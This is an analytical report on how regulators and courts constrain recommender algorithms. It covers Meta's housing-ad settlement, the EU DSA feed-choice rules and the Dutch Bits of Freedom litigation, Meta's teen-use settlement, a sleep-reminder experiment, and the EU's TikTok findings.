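The Justice Department said that Meta had to provide any information necessary to verify compliance, and that the court would settle disputes about this. Guidehouse worked from totals for each ad and did not run test ads. It could confirm that Meta's arithmetic was correct and that the procedure worked on invented data, but it could not independently confirm that Meta had counted the impressions of real ads correctly.

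In the 18 pairs of ads tested for race, every ad run without the system had a variance above 10%. Every ad run with it was below 10%, and 15 were below 5%. But Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads that the system had adjusted. Those ads were bound to look fairly close to their own average. A second estimate, based on the number of voters Meta had matched in each group, was almost the same, which makes the result more believable. The test is good evidence that the system reduces racial skew, but it cannot show whether 83.8% of real housing ads met the limit.

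The U.S. Department of Justice and Meta describe the agreement differently. The department concluded that the system would "substantially reduce" the variances, and Kristen Clarke, who then led its civil rights division, called the agreement a step towards holding Meta accountable for "unlawful algorithmic bias". Meta presents the system as its own attempt to make progress on a problem that has no agreed solution. In *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), it says it hopes the system will encourage consensus on how to deliver ads fairly. Both descriptions are partly true, since the court made Meta build the system, but no one, including the court, had a settled definition of fair delivery.

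### Ads without a court-ordered target

When Meta launched the system, it promised to extend it to job and credit ads in the United States within a year, which the settlement did not require. Meta did so, but the targets cover only housing ads. Imana and colleagues tested the extension with the hair-product ad on three audiences. When they declared it as a housing ad, 43–44% of the people who saw it were Black. When they declared it as a job or credit ad, the share was 55–60%, not far below the 60–65% with no declaration, and the variance stayed above 10%.

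One ad is weak evidence of how Meta treats all job and credit ads. If the pattern is general, though, the same software reduces skew much less without a set limit. Meta could show whether it is general by publishing the share of job and credit ads that stay within 10%, as it had to for housing ads.

The agreement was due to end on 27 June 2026, and no readily available public record shows whether the parties extended it or whether Meta still runs the system. Meta had to submit a compliance report every four months, so five more reporting periods should have ended between the last one in the table and that date. The Fair Housing Act applies to Meta with or without the agreement, but it contains no 10% limit and does not require Meta to pay a reviewer.

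## The right to a feed without profiling

Under the housing settlement, Meta had to change what its algorithm produced. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, takes a different approach in Articles 27 and 38. Under these two articles a company may go on ranking for engagement, but it has to explain the ranking, and the largest platforms must offer users a way out of it. (The largest platforms also have a separate duty to reduce systemic risks.)

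### What Articles 27 and 38 require

According to *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026), Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems and any ways users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering items, users must be able to switch between them directly and easily in the part of the app where the items appear.

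Article 38 applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must provide at least one option that does not use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict a person's interests. Instagram's main feed and its Reels section therefore each need one. The rule can also apply to online shops. The European Commission has opened proceedings against the clothing retailer Shein that partly concern this requirement, according to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #8*.

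Neither article mentions chronological order. Showing everyone the same list of the day's most popular posts would involve no profiling, though it would still rank by engagement. A platform could also rank by quality ratings, which don't depend on the viewer. Meta's option without profiling shows posts by time, and much of the public debate treats "not profiled" and "chronological" as the same thing.

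The disclosure duty is fairly weak. Meta's public explanation, *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, describes several models working together and says that the models and their input signals "change frequently". The law does not require exact weights, so a company can comply without letting anyone work out whether a comment counts as much as one like or fifteen.

### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

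Facebook and Instagram already had a feed without profiling in 2025, and the dispute was over how hard it was to find and keep. If users chose it, both platforms switched them back to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, also complained that Meta hid the option behind a logo and that users who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages.

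In April 2025 Bits of Freedom and other organisations complained about Meta to the Irish regulator, which supervises the company because its EU subsidiary is in Dublin. Bits of Freedom also asked Meta to change the apps. When Meta refused and talks failed, the group sought an urgent ruling from the Amsterdam District Court (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). Dutch parliamentary elections were due on 29 October.

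The court ruled against Meta on 2 October, and *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes its reasoning. The court reasoned that a user has to take a deliberate step to select the feed without profiling, so moving around the app can't count as a decision to undo that step. It also considered that making people choose again at every visit causes "choice fatigue", contrary to Article 25, the DSA's ban on manipulative design.

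The court gave Meta two orders covering users in the Netherlands. Meta had to keep a person's choice of feed when they changed sections or reopened the app. It also had to make the option of a feed without profiling directly and easily accessible in the places where the court had found it was not: Instagram's home page on Android, and the Reels sections and Facebook home page on every version. Meta had two weeks to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million.

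Meta argued that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the election. Fabbri sees the combination as a sign that Meta never meant to comply. That may be too harsh, since lawyers often offer inconsistent fallback arguments. On 28 October, the day before the vote, the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year, and it later acknowledged that the two-week deadline had not been realistic. But Meta had most of the changes in place by 6 January 2026, just over three months after the ruling and in about half its shortest estimate.

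On 10 March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld both orders against Meta without re-examining whether it had broken the DSA. According to the judgment, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), Meta had withdrawn its objections on that point and planned to raise them in full proceedings. The remaining dispute was mostly about urgency and money. The court doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, though Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days instead of 50, and further delay would cost it nothing more.

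The same judgment shows that "directly and easily accessible" may require little. On iPhones, Instagram users reach the alternative feed through a small arrow beside the words "For You". Bits of Freedom said many people would not understand the arrow, but the judges found it a common enough symbol for a menu. They did not decide whether Meta may remove features from the alternative feed, because Bits of Freedom raised this complaint without attaching a claim to it. A company could still make the option easy to find and keep, but unpleasant enough that few people would want it.

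### Checking a setting from outside

Bits of Freedom spent months testing Meta's feed settings, as it recounts in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), even though a feed setting should be far easier to audit than a ranking objective because anyone can open the app and try it. Meta introduced the changes in stages, and about 4% of users still had the old design in March, which Meta told the court was due to technical faults. Meta also regularly shows different groups of users different versions of its apps, so testers who saw something unexpected couldn't tell whether it was an experiment, a fault or a failure to comply.

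By August 2026, Bits of Freedom had concluded that Meta now seemed to be following all the orders. This conclusion is persuasive because Bits of Freedom was the opponent with the most reason to find a breach. The two sides were still discussing whether Meta had met every deadline.

Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will consider whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. A ruling for Meta could bring back the design used elsewhere in the EU. According to PYMNTS, the company told reporters that it was "confident in our compliance with the DSA".

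### The Irish investigations

The Dutch orders apply only in the Netherlands, but the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, can deal with the apps more broadly. On 5 May 2026 it opened two investigations into Meta, which it announced in *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026). One covers whether people can choose and change their recommender system directly and easily, under Article 27(3), and the other covers whether the design uses deception or manipulation to steer users away from the option without profiling, under Article 25(1).

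The second question can rule out designs that the first would allow. An app might put the option one tap away but steer people away from it, for example with a discouraging message every time they open the feed. EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026) traces the investigations to the complaint of April 2025, so they began more than a year later. By then the Amsterdam court had ruled and Meta had changed its apps for Dutch users.

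Meta could be fined up to 6% of its turnover, which would amount to billions of euros. The company rejected any suggestion of a breach (Brandstätter, *Meta under two Irish DSA probes over recommenders, interface design*, 2026). In July it asked a court to halt both inquiries (The Irish Times, *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations*, 2026).

Meta said of the Dutch case that the Commission and European regulators should handle such matters, not national courts. This argument has some merit, since a separate reading of Article 27 in each country would be inconvenient for companies and users. But Fabbri notes that, as of July 2026, the Commission had issued no official interpretation of what Article 27(3) requires of a design. It had only recently sought outside experts to help find out, among other things, how often people switch to a feed without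 profiling. Until regulators know that, they can't tell whether the right has much practical effect.

### What changes when the ranking goes

The best evidence on chronological feeds at Meta comes from an experiment during the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues (*Science*, 2023) moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there.

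The chronological feed changed what users saw in both good and bad ways. On both platforms, it contained more political content and more material from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, it contained less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The feed did not significantly change users' polarisation, political knowledge or the other main attitudes the researchers measured.

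The increase in untrustworthy material is a real drawback. Facebook's usual ranking uses predictions of whether a post is clickbait and whether its source is authoritative, while a feed ordered purely by time does not. Users can keep that protection under Article 38, because a platform can demote a bad source without knowing anything about the reader. The lack of any effect on attitudes is weaker evidence about ranking than it appears, because people kept the accounts they already followed, and ranking had probably led them to some of those accounts, as it did on X.

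Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said at an Australian press briefing in September 2026 that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He blamed the large number of posts from companies, brands and publishers. These are the company's own claims, and Mosseri gave no figure for satisfaction.

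Constantin replies that less engagement is what legislators are hoping for. This addresses the 50% figure but not satisfaction, which would matter a lot if Meta published the surveys. The complaint about publishers is plausible, since news organisations also took up far more of the chronological feed than of the ranked one on X. But users there preferred the ranked selection only slightly, a much smaller difference than the collapse Mosseri describes. The gap may be larger on Instagram, which is a different product. If the alternative feed has fewer features, as Bits of Freedom complained, that could also lower satisfaction, regardless of how posts are ordered.

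### Australia's proposal

Mosseri was speaking because Australia was consulting on a draft Digital Duty of Care bill. Accounts of the plan differ on whether ranking would be on by default. Constantin describes a duty to prompt users to turn ranking off. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, describes chronological feeds as the default, with ranking only for people who opt in. On 10 September the bill was still a draft.

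A prompt makes everyone decide once, while a chronological default also changes the feed for the many people who never touch their settings. The default would therefore do more to reduce time on the apps, but it would also expose more people to whatever gets worse without ranking. The DSA takes a cautious approach, letting platforms keep the profiled feed as the default until users switch.

Hutchinson sees Australia as a possible trial for other countries. The trial could be very informative if the government required platforms to keep a holdout group and publish the results. Otherwise, the main figures will again come from company executives.

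### Do people choose the algorithm that serves them?

A right to choose protects people only if they can tell which option is better for them. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) tests whether they can. It uses lotteries because an experimenter can calculate how good a lottery is for a particular person, but not how good a feed is.

The 284 American participants first answered a question that revealed their attitude to risk. They then chose from ranked lists of lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10. One algorithm put the best lotteries for that person at the top. The other, the "platform algorithm", also counted the cost of the payouts against them:

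$$S = U - \frac{E}{10}$$

Here $U$ is the lottery's value to the person on a scale from 0 to 1, and $E$ is its average payout in dollars.

Take a cautious person for whom a coin toss between $10 and nothing is worth only $2.50.

| Lottery | Average payout | Value to this person | Platform algorithm's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 or $10, with equal chances | $7.50 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| $5 for certain | $5.00 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

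The platform algorithm ranks the first lottery below the second, even though the first can never pay less. The algorithm exploits the person's caution by recommending something safe and cheap.

Participants made ten choices with each algorithm, labelled only "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2". They noticed some difference between the two, taking the top item 44.6% of the time with the better algorithm and 21.3% with the platform algorithm. Even so, the platform algorithm led them to choose lotteries that paid about $0.70 less on average.

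For the last ten rounds, each participant got $1 to spend on raising their chance of getting the algorithm they chose. A 50% chance was free, and each extra percentage point cost two cents. People paid $0.14 on average for the better algorithm, which raised its chance to 57%. The amount a person had gained from it explained almost none of the variation in what they paid. Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers.

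The experiment's design weakens that conclusion. Spending the whole dollar raised the chance of getting the better algorithm by 50 percentage points, so if that algorithm was worth $0.70 more, the expected gain was only $0.35. As Schleef acknowledges, paying nothing earned the most money whatever a person's attitude to risk. Someone who understood the algorithms perfectly might therefore have paid nothing, and a group of such people would also show no link between gain and payment.

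The experiment is stronger evidence that people misjudge how much money an algorithm is worth than that they would choose the wrong one if both were free, as they are under Article 38. Schleef expects real platforms to be harder to judge than lotteries because products differ in many more ways. But someone who has used Instagram for years has had far more than the experiment's ten rounds to form an opinion, and the law entitles them to an explanation that the participants did not get.

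### Controls finer than an off switch

Many people may want neither the current profiled feed nor a plain list of new posts. Meta's Your Algorithm lets them adjust the profile. On Instagram's Reels, it shows the topics Meta thinks a person likes and lets them remove topics or add others, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*. They can't use it to ask for fewer ads. Meta later brought the tool to Instagram's main feed, and in October 2026 it began letting Facebook users describe what they want in their own words, with a large language model interpreting the descriptions.

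Such tools give users less control over the kinds of posts they get than Meta's *User Control* page suggests by presenting them as a way to put users in charge. Trattner notes that Meta combines users' instructions with its existing signals. Hutchinson (2026) explains in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that when someone adds an interest, Facebook gives the topic extra weight only for a limited period.

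MySky, the Bluesky feed that gives weight to constructive posts, lets users control more of how their feed is put together. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026), written by the feed's makers, describes a settings panel that follows the stages of an ordinary recommender system. Users first set how much of the feed comes from accounts they follow, posts those accounts liked, authors and topics they have liked before, and posts popular across the network. Raising one share lowers the others. They then set how much the ranking rewards engaging posts and how much it rewards constructive ones. Finally, they set the penalties for repeated authors and topics.

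Adjusting these weights can change which post comes first, as in the earlier two-post example. Facebook's ranking team chose the weights for everyone in 2018, whereas MySky lets each reader choose them.

MySky still predicts what each person will like, share or comment on, so it would not count as a feed without profiling while those predictions are switched on. Its makers also decide what "constructive" means before users adjust the sliders. But MySky lets users see the trade-off, which neither Your Algorithm nor an off switch does. MySky's users sought out such a feed, so they are a poor guide to how many Instagram users would open a panel of sliders.

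### When an instruction conflicts with later behaviour

Trattner imagines someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing content about the illness. The person tells the app to stop, and a month later reads one article on the subject. An engagement model would treat that click as renewed interest.

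A topic that a user has asked not to see can return if the system stores the instruction as a penalty rather than a constraint. Suppose posts about an illness have a predicted engagement score of 0.9 and a post needs 0.6 to appear. A penalty of 0.4 lowers the posts to 0.5, which hides them. But a few clicks might raise the prediction to 1.1, and the posts would then return with a score of 0.7, even though the user never changed the instruction. A constraint would keep them out whatever the prediction.

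Trattner argues for the constraint, under which an explicit pause or removal of a topic should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. The system can keep adapting its response to a softer request to "show less". The Amsterdam court applied similar reasoning to the whole feed when it held that moving around an app does not cancel a user's choice. Articles 27 and 38 do not clearly extend this protection to single topics. The Commission's guidelines on protecting minors recommend that feedback have lasting effects, but they are voluntary.

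The case for letting behaviour count is that people change their minds and forget their settings. Someone who blocked football after a bad season may be reading about it every day two years later. A company could ask them whether to lift the block rather than lifting it silently. If a person asks for more physics but never opens any of it, letting the extra weight fade, as Facebook does, seems sensible. Letting a block fade is worse, because it brings back what the person rejected.

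Software will also misjudge what falls under a topic. A reader who wants fewer disaster videos may still want a local newspaper's report on a flood, so Trattner wants apps to show how they interpreted a request and let the user correct it. He also proposes testing whether an excluded topic returns too early and whether "show less" reduces how often a topic appears, compared with a suitable baseline. Outsiders could run both tests with test accounts, without access to the ranking code. But like Bits of Freedom, they would not know which version of the app each account was getting.

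## Limits on teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook

Controls such as Your Algorithm and MySky's sliders change what a feed contains. In August 2026, Meta accepted limits on when and for how long American teenagers can use its feeds.

It did so to settle a lawsuit that US states had filed in October 2023. The states accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, misleading families about the risks, and illegally collecting data on children under 13. The trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) reports that a coalition of 51 attorneys general announced a deal eight days later. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that a federal judge approved it the same day.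 Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

Meta will pay the states between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion over ten years. Meta's own figure of about $18 billion and the total in the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) probably both include a separate agreement with Texas. The guaranteed instalments of $1.17 billion a year are about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* puts at $201 billion. Meetali Jain, who directs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, told Hendrix (2026), in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*, that the money is "really a rounding error for Meta". This slightly understates the amount, since Meta expected to record an expense of about $10 billion in a single quarter, and its advertising revenue in the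 quarter before was $59 billion.

### Time limits and a night block

By default, Meta must limit teenagers to a combined two hours a day across its apps and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can loosen either limit. Meta must also mute notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, and interrupt teenagers with a "productive pause" after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day. The pauses are due by late December 2026 and most other changes by late February 2027, so nobody yet knows how the limits affect teenagers.

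Messaging and settings stay available throughout and don't count towards the two-hour limit. Videos of at least 22 minutes don't count either, unless someone has padded them to reach that length. When a teenager hits the limit, Meta must not suggest messaging, a long video or another Meta app. That rule applies only at the cut-off, so a ranking system tuned for engagement could still start ranking long videos higher earlier in the day, because they don't count towards the limit.

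Two hours is a generous limit compared with the 46 minutes a day in Meta's internal milestones for Instagram. That figure is an average across users of all ages, and teenagers may well spend longer, but the limit will probably affect only fairly heavy users. It also restricts time, not the number of visits, so Meta could keep trying to get teenagers to visit more often within the two hours.

### What the settlement requires of the feed

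The settlement gives Meta four months to let teenagers choose a home feed that shows posts from the accounts they follow in chronological order. It does not change the ranking objective. Meta must offer this choice within ten days of identifying a new teenage account and again every 90 days, unless the teenager turns the reminders off, and it may not preselect or favour either option. Parents who use Meta's supervision tools can impose the chronological feed, and the teenager then needs their approval to switch back. Teenagers can also turn off autoplay, and Meta must hide like counts from them by default.

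These terms are more precise about prompts than Article 38 of the DSA, but they apply only to the home feed, while the European right also covers Reels.

Jain's main objection is that none of this disrupts personalisation, which she considers the main driver of Meta's business. Jennifer King of Stanford also told Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, that the deal does not address infinite scroll. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, was more positive. He expects the option to turn off ranked feeds, along with quieter notifications and hidden like counts, to reduce compulsive use and social comparison. Both sides may be right, since an option can help the teenagers who use it without changing anything for the rest.

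### Terms that depend on rivals

Some limits become stricter if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent ones, whether by signing an agreement, because a law requires it, or voluntarily with an auditor's certificate. They would also need age checks at least as strict as Meta's and at least five years of outside audits.

| | Initial terms | If all three rivals accept equivalent limits |
|---|---|---|
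| Daily limit | 2 hours in total | 1 hour per app, 2 hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of these limits | 5 years | Up to 10 years |
| Payment to the states | $12.2 billion | $17.2 billion, if the most profitable rivals also pay |

The California Attorney General describes the stricter daily limit as one hour, but under the more detailed terms that PPC Land reports, a teenager who already splits two hours evenly between Instagram and Facebook would notice no change.

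A second condition on the extra $5 billion is that any of the three rivals with annual profits above $10 billion must owe the states at least as much as Meta's extra payment. The states therefore have a large financial incentive to reach similar terms with TikTok and YouTube. The Free Speech Center reported that neither TikTok nor YouTube's owner, Google, responded to requests for comment.

Meta (2026) argued that the protections will be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. This is reasonable, because a teenager locked out of Instagram at midnight can open TikTok. It also serves Meta's interest in not being the only company to turn young users away. Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, told Hendrix that he sees the deal as a "Trojan horse" with which the industry hopes to steer regulation towards self-regulation and make it harder for new kinds of platform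 to emerge. The deal's terms partly address the second worry, because a new platform counts only once it has at least 5 million American teenagers a month and they spend an average of at least 30 minutes a day on it.

Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called the deal a "win-win situation" for the states, Meta, parents and minors in an interview with Scientific American. James Steyer, the head of the child-safety group Common Sense Media, took it as proof that "the prospect of paying real money works". Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child-safety leader who testified at the trial, warned parents and officials not to treat the deal as a sign that the danger had passed.

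### What the auditor can see

Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices will choose an independent auditor, who will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. The audits will last five years, according to the privacy group EPIC. The auditor can report concerns directly to the states. Meta must write a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but it does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations.

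This is deeper access than Guidehouse had when it checked Meta's housing ads. Guidehouse published its reports, but the states will apparently have to keep the new ones confidential, according to what Jeff Allen, the former Facebook data scientist who found Twitter's reaction weights, told Bansal and Hendrix. The public is therefore unlikely to see the data.

The time limits are easy to test from outside, since anyone with a teenager's account can see whether the app locks after two hours. It is much harder to check whether Meta knows which users are teenagers. The settlement limits how many teenagers Meta may misclassify as adults, who have no time limit. Within a year, if Meta licenses a commercial method of checking age, it may misclassify no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 and 10% of those aged 16 and 17. For a method it builds itself, the first-year limits are 7% and 14%. An accredited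 outside body must test the methods every year.

Unlike the housing agreement, which capped the skew in who saw an ad, the settlement sets no target for compulsive use, the outcome the states sued over. Meta could meet every numerical requirement in the settlement without any fall in compulsive use. It must give the auditor data on how the pauses perform among heavier users, but it can then leave the pauses unchanged and still be presumed compliant if it documents its reasons.

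### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

A prompt to stop can have the opposite effect. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds, in which they told viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking score of these clips for a random 10% of users:

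$$S = f(\text{user}, \text{video}, \text{context}) + b$$

Here $f$ is the ordinary score and $b$ is a small bonus, whose size the platform kept secret. The bonus applied only between 1 and 5 a.m., and only until the person had received one reminder. An average user gets about 400 videos a day, so the campaign changed at most one of them.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treated group with 100,000 from the control group. Even with the bonus, only about 18.5% of the treated users received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

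| Change compared with the control group | Campaign week | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% in each of the next eight weeks |
| Total time on the app | +2.18% | About +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks, then no detectable effect |
| Time watching live streams | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

Since most treated users never saw a reminder, the effect on those who did must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who saw a reminder only because of the bonus, a surprisingly large effect for one short clip.

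The basic finding looks solid. Users who never opened the app at night showed no effect, as one would expect if the bonus caused the rise. The standard errors are calculated as if each person's eight days were independent, so they are too small. But even if the days were perfectly correlated, the correct errors would be only about 2.8 times as large, and the increases in late-night and total use would remain significant.

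### How the recommender may have learned from the reminder

Luo and colleagues explain the result as a form of accidental exploration:

1. The system underestimates someone's interest in celebrity videos. It shows them few, so it gets little evidence that its estimate is wrong.
2. The bonus puts a celebrity clip into the feed anyway.
3. The person watches it, and the system records interest in this kind of video, whatever the celebrity was saying.
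4. At its next update, the system recommends more videos of related kinds. They suit the person better, so the person stays longer, even after the bonus has ended.

The same problem of hidden minority tastes arose in the earlier model of popular and niche videos, but here the exploration came from a public-health campaign.

A different explanation is that the clips worked as advertising, making people keener on celebrities without any change in the recommender. To separate the two, the researchers split viewing into what the system offered and how people responded:

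$$\text{videos played} = \text{videos recommended} \times \text{share of those that the user plays}$$

Games grew more than any other category as a share of the feed. Users in the control group received 17.5 games videos a day and played 6.5 of them, or 37%. During the campaign, treated users received about 18.7 a day and played 7.2, or 38%. So most of the extra viewing came from the system recommending more games videos. Some of that increase happened because people scrolled for longer, but games' share of all recommendations also rose by almost 4%, and that rise lasted for the next eight weeks.

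The researchers then scored each of 38 categories by how often it had appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment. People became a little more willing to play videos in almost every category, with no significant link to the score (p = 0.23). If the clips had advertised celebrity content, the increase should have been mainly in the closely related categories. The system's recommendations did shift towards those categories (p < 0.001). The clips also had no effect on live streams, which the short-video recommender does not select, and this counts against the idea that they made people fonder of the platform in general.

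This is decent evidence that the recommender learned, but it has gaps. Celebrity entertainment is the category closest to the clips, yet its share of recommendations rose only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, much less than the share for games. Even the fifth of users with the least celebrity content were already getting roughly three such videos in every 400, so it is odd that one more could change the system's recommendations so much. Luo and colleagues expected the largest shift among people with moderate earlier exposure and found that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

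Time of day could also explain part of the change. The platform uses it in ranking, and night-time feeds may contain more games and less news. If the reminder got people into the habit of staying up, their feeds would shift even if the system had learned nothing new about them. A more direct test would be to exclude some users' reactions to the reminder from the training data and check whether their late-night use still rose.

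Meta's night block covers the same hours as this experiment, and it can't keep anyone scrolling while it is in force. The productive pauses are more like the reminder, but they could avoid the reminder's problem if Meta shows them outside the ranked feed and doesn't train on how people react. To test this, the auditor would need to compare teenagers who get the pauses with a group who don't, and follow both groups for months, since late-night use in the Chinese experiment was still higher eight weeks after the campaign.

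### State laws that turn personalised feeds off

New York and California reverse the settlement's default by allowing minors a personalised feed only if a parent agrees. If Luo and colleagues are right about the mechanism, such a rule would also prevent this kind of backfire, because a feed that doesn't use a person's behaviour can't adapt to it.

New York passed its SAFE for Kids Act in 2024, and the attorney general issued the final rules on 28 July 2026 (Inside Privacy, *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*). From 25 January 2027, platforms will need verifiable parental consent before giving minors an "addictive feed" or sending them notifications at night. The law covers platforms where at least 20% of users' interactions come from personalised feeds (Crowell & Moring, *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features*, 2026).

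The law may not take effect on time. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued in November 2026, arguing that the Act violates the First Amendment's free-speech protections (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). It has asked a federal judge to block the rules before January (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules*, 2026). Child-safety groups led by Common Sense Media (2026) strongly support the rules.

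California's SB 976 has already survived one such challenge. On 9 September 2025, a federal appeals court allowed the state to enforce the law's ban on showing minors addictive feeds without parental consent, according to Hunton's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Addictive Social Media Feed Ban*. The court held that whether a feed expresses a platform's own views depends on the facts, and that NetChoice had not shown that most uses of the law would be unconstitutional. It did not decide that every such feed falls outside the First Amendment. The ruling was preliminary and does not bind the judge in New York.

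So far, the California law has applied only to users a platform knows are minors, which gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages. From 1 January 2027, a platform will have to apply it to everyone it can't reasonably determine to be an adult, as Mondaq's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* explains. The appeals court considered it too early to rule on that requirement.

The court blocked California's requirement to hide like counts from minors by default, according to the San Joaquin Valley Sun's *Appeals court largely upholds Calif. Law limiting social media for children*. In the settlement, Meta has now agreed to hide them. One advantage of settling over legislating is that a company can accept a restriction that a state might be unable to impose. But the settlement binds only Meta, while the state laws also apply to its rivals.

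A chronological default also has drawbacks, such as the increase in untrustworthy material in the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram. But those results come from an election campaign and may not apply to teenagers. The New York and California laws will provide better evidence if they stay in force and someone outside the companies can measure their effects.

### European proposals

The European Commission published its proposed Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The act would cover businesses that deal with consumers, not only large platforms. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). As drafted, it would start to apply a year after becoming law and let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. It leaves age checks to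 a separate proposal, the EU KIDS Act.

Article 17 of the draft covers features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and rewards for daily streaks. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), it would mostly require companies to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered turning them off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In its consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted these features to be opt-in. That figure excludes everyone who opposed action, so it is a poor guide to public opinion.

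Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the digital rights network EDRi, fears a repeat of cookie banners, where confusing controls frustrate people until someone proposes weakening the law. Meta kept switching Dutch users back to the profiled feed, which shows how a company can undermine an off switch. The draft might prevent some of this, because it would also ban repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.

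## TikTok's For You feed under the EU's Digital Services Act

An off switch doesn't change the default feed for people who don't use it. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA apply to the default feed, and the European Commission is using them to press TikTok to change how it ranks videos on its main feed, For You.

### What Articles 34 and 35 require

The two articles, like the right to a feed without profiling, apply only to the largest platforms and search engines. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including the spread of illegal content, damage to elections, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being. They must also consider how the design of their recommender systems influences each risk.

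Article 35 requires very large platforms such as TikTok to reduce the risks they find. As Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the measures must be reasonable, proportionate and effective, and fit the specific risk. Adapting the recommender system is one of the examples in the law.

Neither article sets a numerical limit like the one on skew in Meta's housing settlement. Under the DSA, each company describes its own risks and chooses its own remedies. Independent auditors review the work under Article 37, and the Commission can later find it inadequate.

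### Three sets of findings in 2026

The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in early 2024 and issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. Preliminary findings are formal accusations that a company can contest before the Commission decides.

The February findings concerned addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised feed. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok's risk assessment disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also thought the screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. It wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender. In July the Commission objected that TikTok recommends videos made by 16- and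 17-year-olds to strangers.

The findings of 6 November cover the ranking in more depth, focusing on the "rabbit hole" effect, in which a feed narrows towards one subject as a person watches. The Commission accuses TikTok of failing to assess this risk properly or reduce it effectively. Officials told Martin (2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*) that they had deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including trends such as "SkinnyTok" and "what I eat in a day". Although one such video may be harmless, the Commission believes that hundreds of them can cause stress, anxiety and low self-esteem and make eating disorders worse (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*).

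### How watching can narrow a feed

TikTok's system treats watching or liking a video as a sign of interest and recommends similar videos, according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). People also look longer at things that upset them, so the system may record an interest they don't have.

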